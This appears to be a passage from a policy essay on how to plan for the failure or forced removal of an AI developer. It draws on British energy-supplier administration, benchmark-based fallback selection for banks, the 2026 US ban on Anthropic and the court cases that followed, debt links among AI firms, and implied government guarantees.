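British energy law is a possible model for combining these pieces. When Bulb, a supplier with about 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021, a court appointed a special administrator whose first duty was to keep energy flowing rather than to pay creditors. The government lent the money for this, and customers kept the same service until Octopus, a rival supplier, took them over 13 months later.

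A similar regime for AI developers would let an administrator run the model for a fixed period and pay for computing power from the reserve. A few engineers would receive a bonus for staying until the end to repair security flaws. On the first day, the administrator would tell customers when the service would stop. It would then sell the weights to an approved buyer or put them in secure storage.

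Ordinary bankruptcy law gives customers less protection. In the United States, a bankrupt company can often keep operating, but can also drop contracts that cost it money. A customer with a licence to the company's intellectual property may keep using it, but cannot force the company to keep maintaining it. This protects a customer who already has the model's weights more than one who uses the model over the internet.

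Keeping the engineers is the hardest part to plan for. Borrowers keep paying interest on a failed bank's loans even if half its staff leave, but rivals could hire a developer's security team within days. The UK already requires designated technology providers to prepare for the end of their services, so a regulator could test a designated developer's plan while the company is healthy.

### Measuring the loss from a switch

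An exit plan that names another model is useful only if that model can do the work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way for a bank to choose a replacement. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combined published results for 288 models on 452 tests and sorted the tests by the kind of work they measure.

The method treats each test as a set of matches between pairs of models. The model with the higher score wins and gains rating points, as in chess. Tests count for more if they still separate the best models, if many models have taken them, and if recent models have. Hudson then rescales the ratings so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A rating of 60 puts a model in roughly the top sixth.

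The fallback for a model is the highest-rated model from a different provider, and the gap between their ratings is how much the bank would lose by switching. Hudson points out that a fallback 2 points lower is very different from one 10 points lower, and that a bank can consider this when deciding how much disruption it can tolerate. If no other provider's model reaches the rating a task needs, the bank depends on its current provider for that task and can't easily switch.

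The rating for an area of banking is normally a plain average over several kinds of work, which can hide a weakness in one of them. In Hudson's scheme, loans and deposits involve both judging the quality of things or people and checking compliance with standards. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Model | Judging quality | Checking compliance | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | 68 | 66 | 67 | |
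| Fallback A | 74 | 56 | 65 | −2 |
| Fallback B | 64 | 64 | 64 | −3 |

A has the better average rating but is a standard deviation worse at checking compliance. A bank that wants to avoid illegal loans should choose B. Hudson warns about this problem and advises banks to look at the separate ratings as well as the average.

The gap is also a rough measure of harm. Winning a test by a tenth of a percentage point raises a model's rating as much as winning by 20 percentage points, so the gap can't show how many more mistakes the fallback would make. Ratings of established models typically shift by up to 2 points when Hudson adds new data, so a 2-point gap could appear or vanish without any change in either model. Public tests of compliance work are scarce, and developers report many of the results themselves. Hudson presents the ratings as a way to choose models for a bank's own tests.

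The fallback model's lower capability may not be the largest cost of switching. Suppose a bank loses £200,000 for every day without a model and needs five days to switch, so it loses £1 million. Retesting costs another £300,000. The fallback makes 400 more errors a month at £100 each, which adds £240,000 over six months. A fallback that made no extra errors would save only that £240,000, while preparing the switch in advance, so that it takes half a day, would save £900,000.

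### A provider removed by decision

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using a leading AI developer that was solvent and still operating. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the users.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of Defense wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to exclude it as a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

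On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is nearly the reverse of the British and European ones, because it removes a supplier instead of supervising it.

Government users had very different amounts of time to stop using Claude. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's, and a memo in early March gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. But the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury Department had removed it within about a week. On 2 March, the first working day after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an exit plan would already have included.

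Contractors had the least certainty. Hegseth's announcement barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products and did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. The order did not apply to many of them, so their reaction resembles the loss of confidence in a bank run.

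Even the military, which had the longest notice, seems to have needed more time. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the move off Anthropic was nearly finished. On 20 October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline, and had not explained the delay.

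The delay may not have been technical, because a court order had suspended part of the ban since March and classified systems need security checks that a hospital's software does not. Still, conditions were better than they would be in most failures. Anthropic had offered to help with the move, other suppliers were available, and its other customers were not all trying to switch at the same time. If the Pentagon needed nearly eight months, 60 days' notice is probably too short for the most demanding users.

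The case also produced evidence on whether a model can keep working after its supplier stops cooperating. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that models already installed on the military's systems do not change by themselves, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut them down. Each new version has to replace the old one completely. A user with an installed copy is therefore safe from a sudden cut-off but still depends on the developer for improvements. The federal appeals court in Washington stressed this dependence, holding that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

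### Two rulings on one supplier

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

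On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, from 2018. The majority read that law as covering any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer wants, whatever the supplier's motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and being declared a threat.

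On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because that court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

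Meanwhile, contractors have to plan without knowing the outcome. MeriTalk reported in April that the label blocked them from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider giving up the company's products entirely. A contractor that can't easily separate its military work from the rest may stop using the products even where the ban does not apply, so a withdrawal can affect more work than it legally covers.

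When the appeals court declined to pause the designation in April, it described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A regulator of hubs would also count the harm to everyone who had built on the company's models. If the government had been required to estimate that harm, it might still have removed Anthropic, but it could have given civilian agencies and contractors the same six months as the military.

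### Debts among AI companies

Insolvency is a real possibility too, because AI companies have borrowed heavily and depend on one another's money. It can spread between them just as it does between banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half to come from outside the largest technology companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt, and warned that borrowing on that scale would increase risks to financial stability.

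Suppose a company builds a data centre for 100, borrowing 80 of it, and rents the whole site to one developer. The developer fails and the next tenant pays 40 percent less, so the site's value falls to 60. The owners lose their 20 and the lenders lose another 20. The chips still work, but the lenders want income from them and will rent them to whoever pays most rather than to the hospitals that were the failed developer's customers.

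Bank rules already apply to such loans. Suppose a bank with Tier 1 capital of 200 lends 40 to the developer and 40 to the data centre company. Each loan is below the large-exposure limit of 50. But the data centre company would probably fail if the developer, its only tenant, failed, so the bank must count the two as one borrower, and the combined 80 exceeds the limit. Supervisors could enforce this rule on bank loans to AI borrowers without any new law, although it would not cover private credit funds or other non-bank lenders.

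Investments create a second set of links. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic failed, both companies would lose a customer as well as an investment. They are rich enough to survive that, but a specialist cloud company that has borrowed to serve one or two developers may not be, so financial supervisors should look first at such companies.

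The companies also all depend on investors' confidence. If lenders came to doubt that AI companies would earn enough to repay their debts, several developers and their cloud suppliers could lose funding in the same month. A plan to sell a failed developer to a healthy rival might then fail for lack of a buyer.

### Whether naming a hub promises a rescue

Lenders may take an official list of hubs as a list of firms that the government won't allow to fail, and so charge those firms less interest. A rate half a percentage point lower on $40 billion of debt would save a hub $200 million a year. The hub could use that money to outgrow smaller rivals, which would entrench the dependence that led to its listing.

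Banks benefited from such an implied guarantee. Economists Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro estimated that expected government support lowered large banks' borrowing costs by about 0.6 percentage points in 2007 and 0.8 points in 2009. The IMF estimated in 2014 that the benefit was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest US banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The guarantee's effect is hard to separate from other reasons large banks borrow cheaply, as the wide ranges in the IMF's estimates suggest.

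The advantage existed before anyone published a list of G-SIBs, so the lists can't have created it. It also seems to have shrunk after regulators introduced the lists, higher capital requirements and resolution plans. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared 42 statistical models. By most of their estimates, large US banks' advantage had fallen or reversed by 2013. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day in 2016 when a judge struck down its designation. Investors evidently thought the extra requirements cost MetLife more than any implied guarantee was worth.

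Requirements for AI hubs are lighter than those for banks so far, so the benefit of an implied government guarantee could outweigh the burden of meeting them. The guarantee would be worth little to Amazon or Microsoft, which can already borrow cheaply, but more to a developer that depends on outside funding. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that new developers face prohibitive costs of entry and that customers would face significant costs if they had to leave a distressed provider. Both conditions make it hard for a government to let a firm fail.

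The question of government support became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a government backstop could help to finance AI chips and data centres. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. At the time, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. It had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would be a subsidy but not a promise of rescue.

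David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major developers and others would replace one that failed. This is a good argument about the industry over several years, but it is less convincing for a hospital that needs its software within days, or if several developers lose their funding at the same time. A government that hasn't planned for those cases may end up paying for a rescue it had ruled out, as officials often did with banks before 2008.

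A resolution plan makes such a refusal more believable, because it protects the service while letting the owners lose their money. The plan also needs a rule about who can buy a failed developer. By Menlo Ventures' figures for mid-2025, a merger of the two largest developers would have created one with 57 percent of business use. An administrator with 90 days of prepaid computing could instead let customers move to several rivals. It could sell to the largest rival only if no one else could keep the service running.
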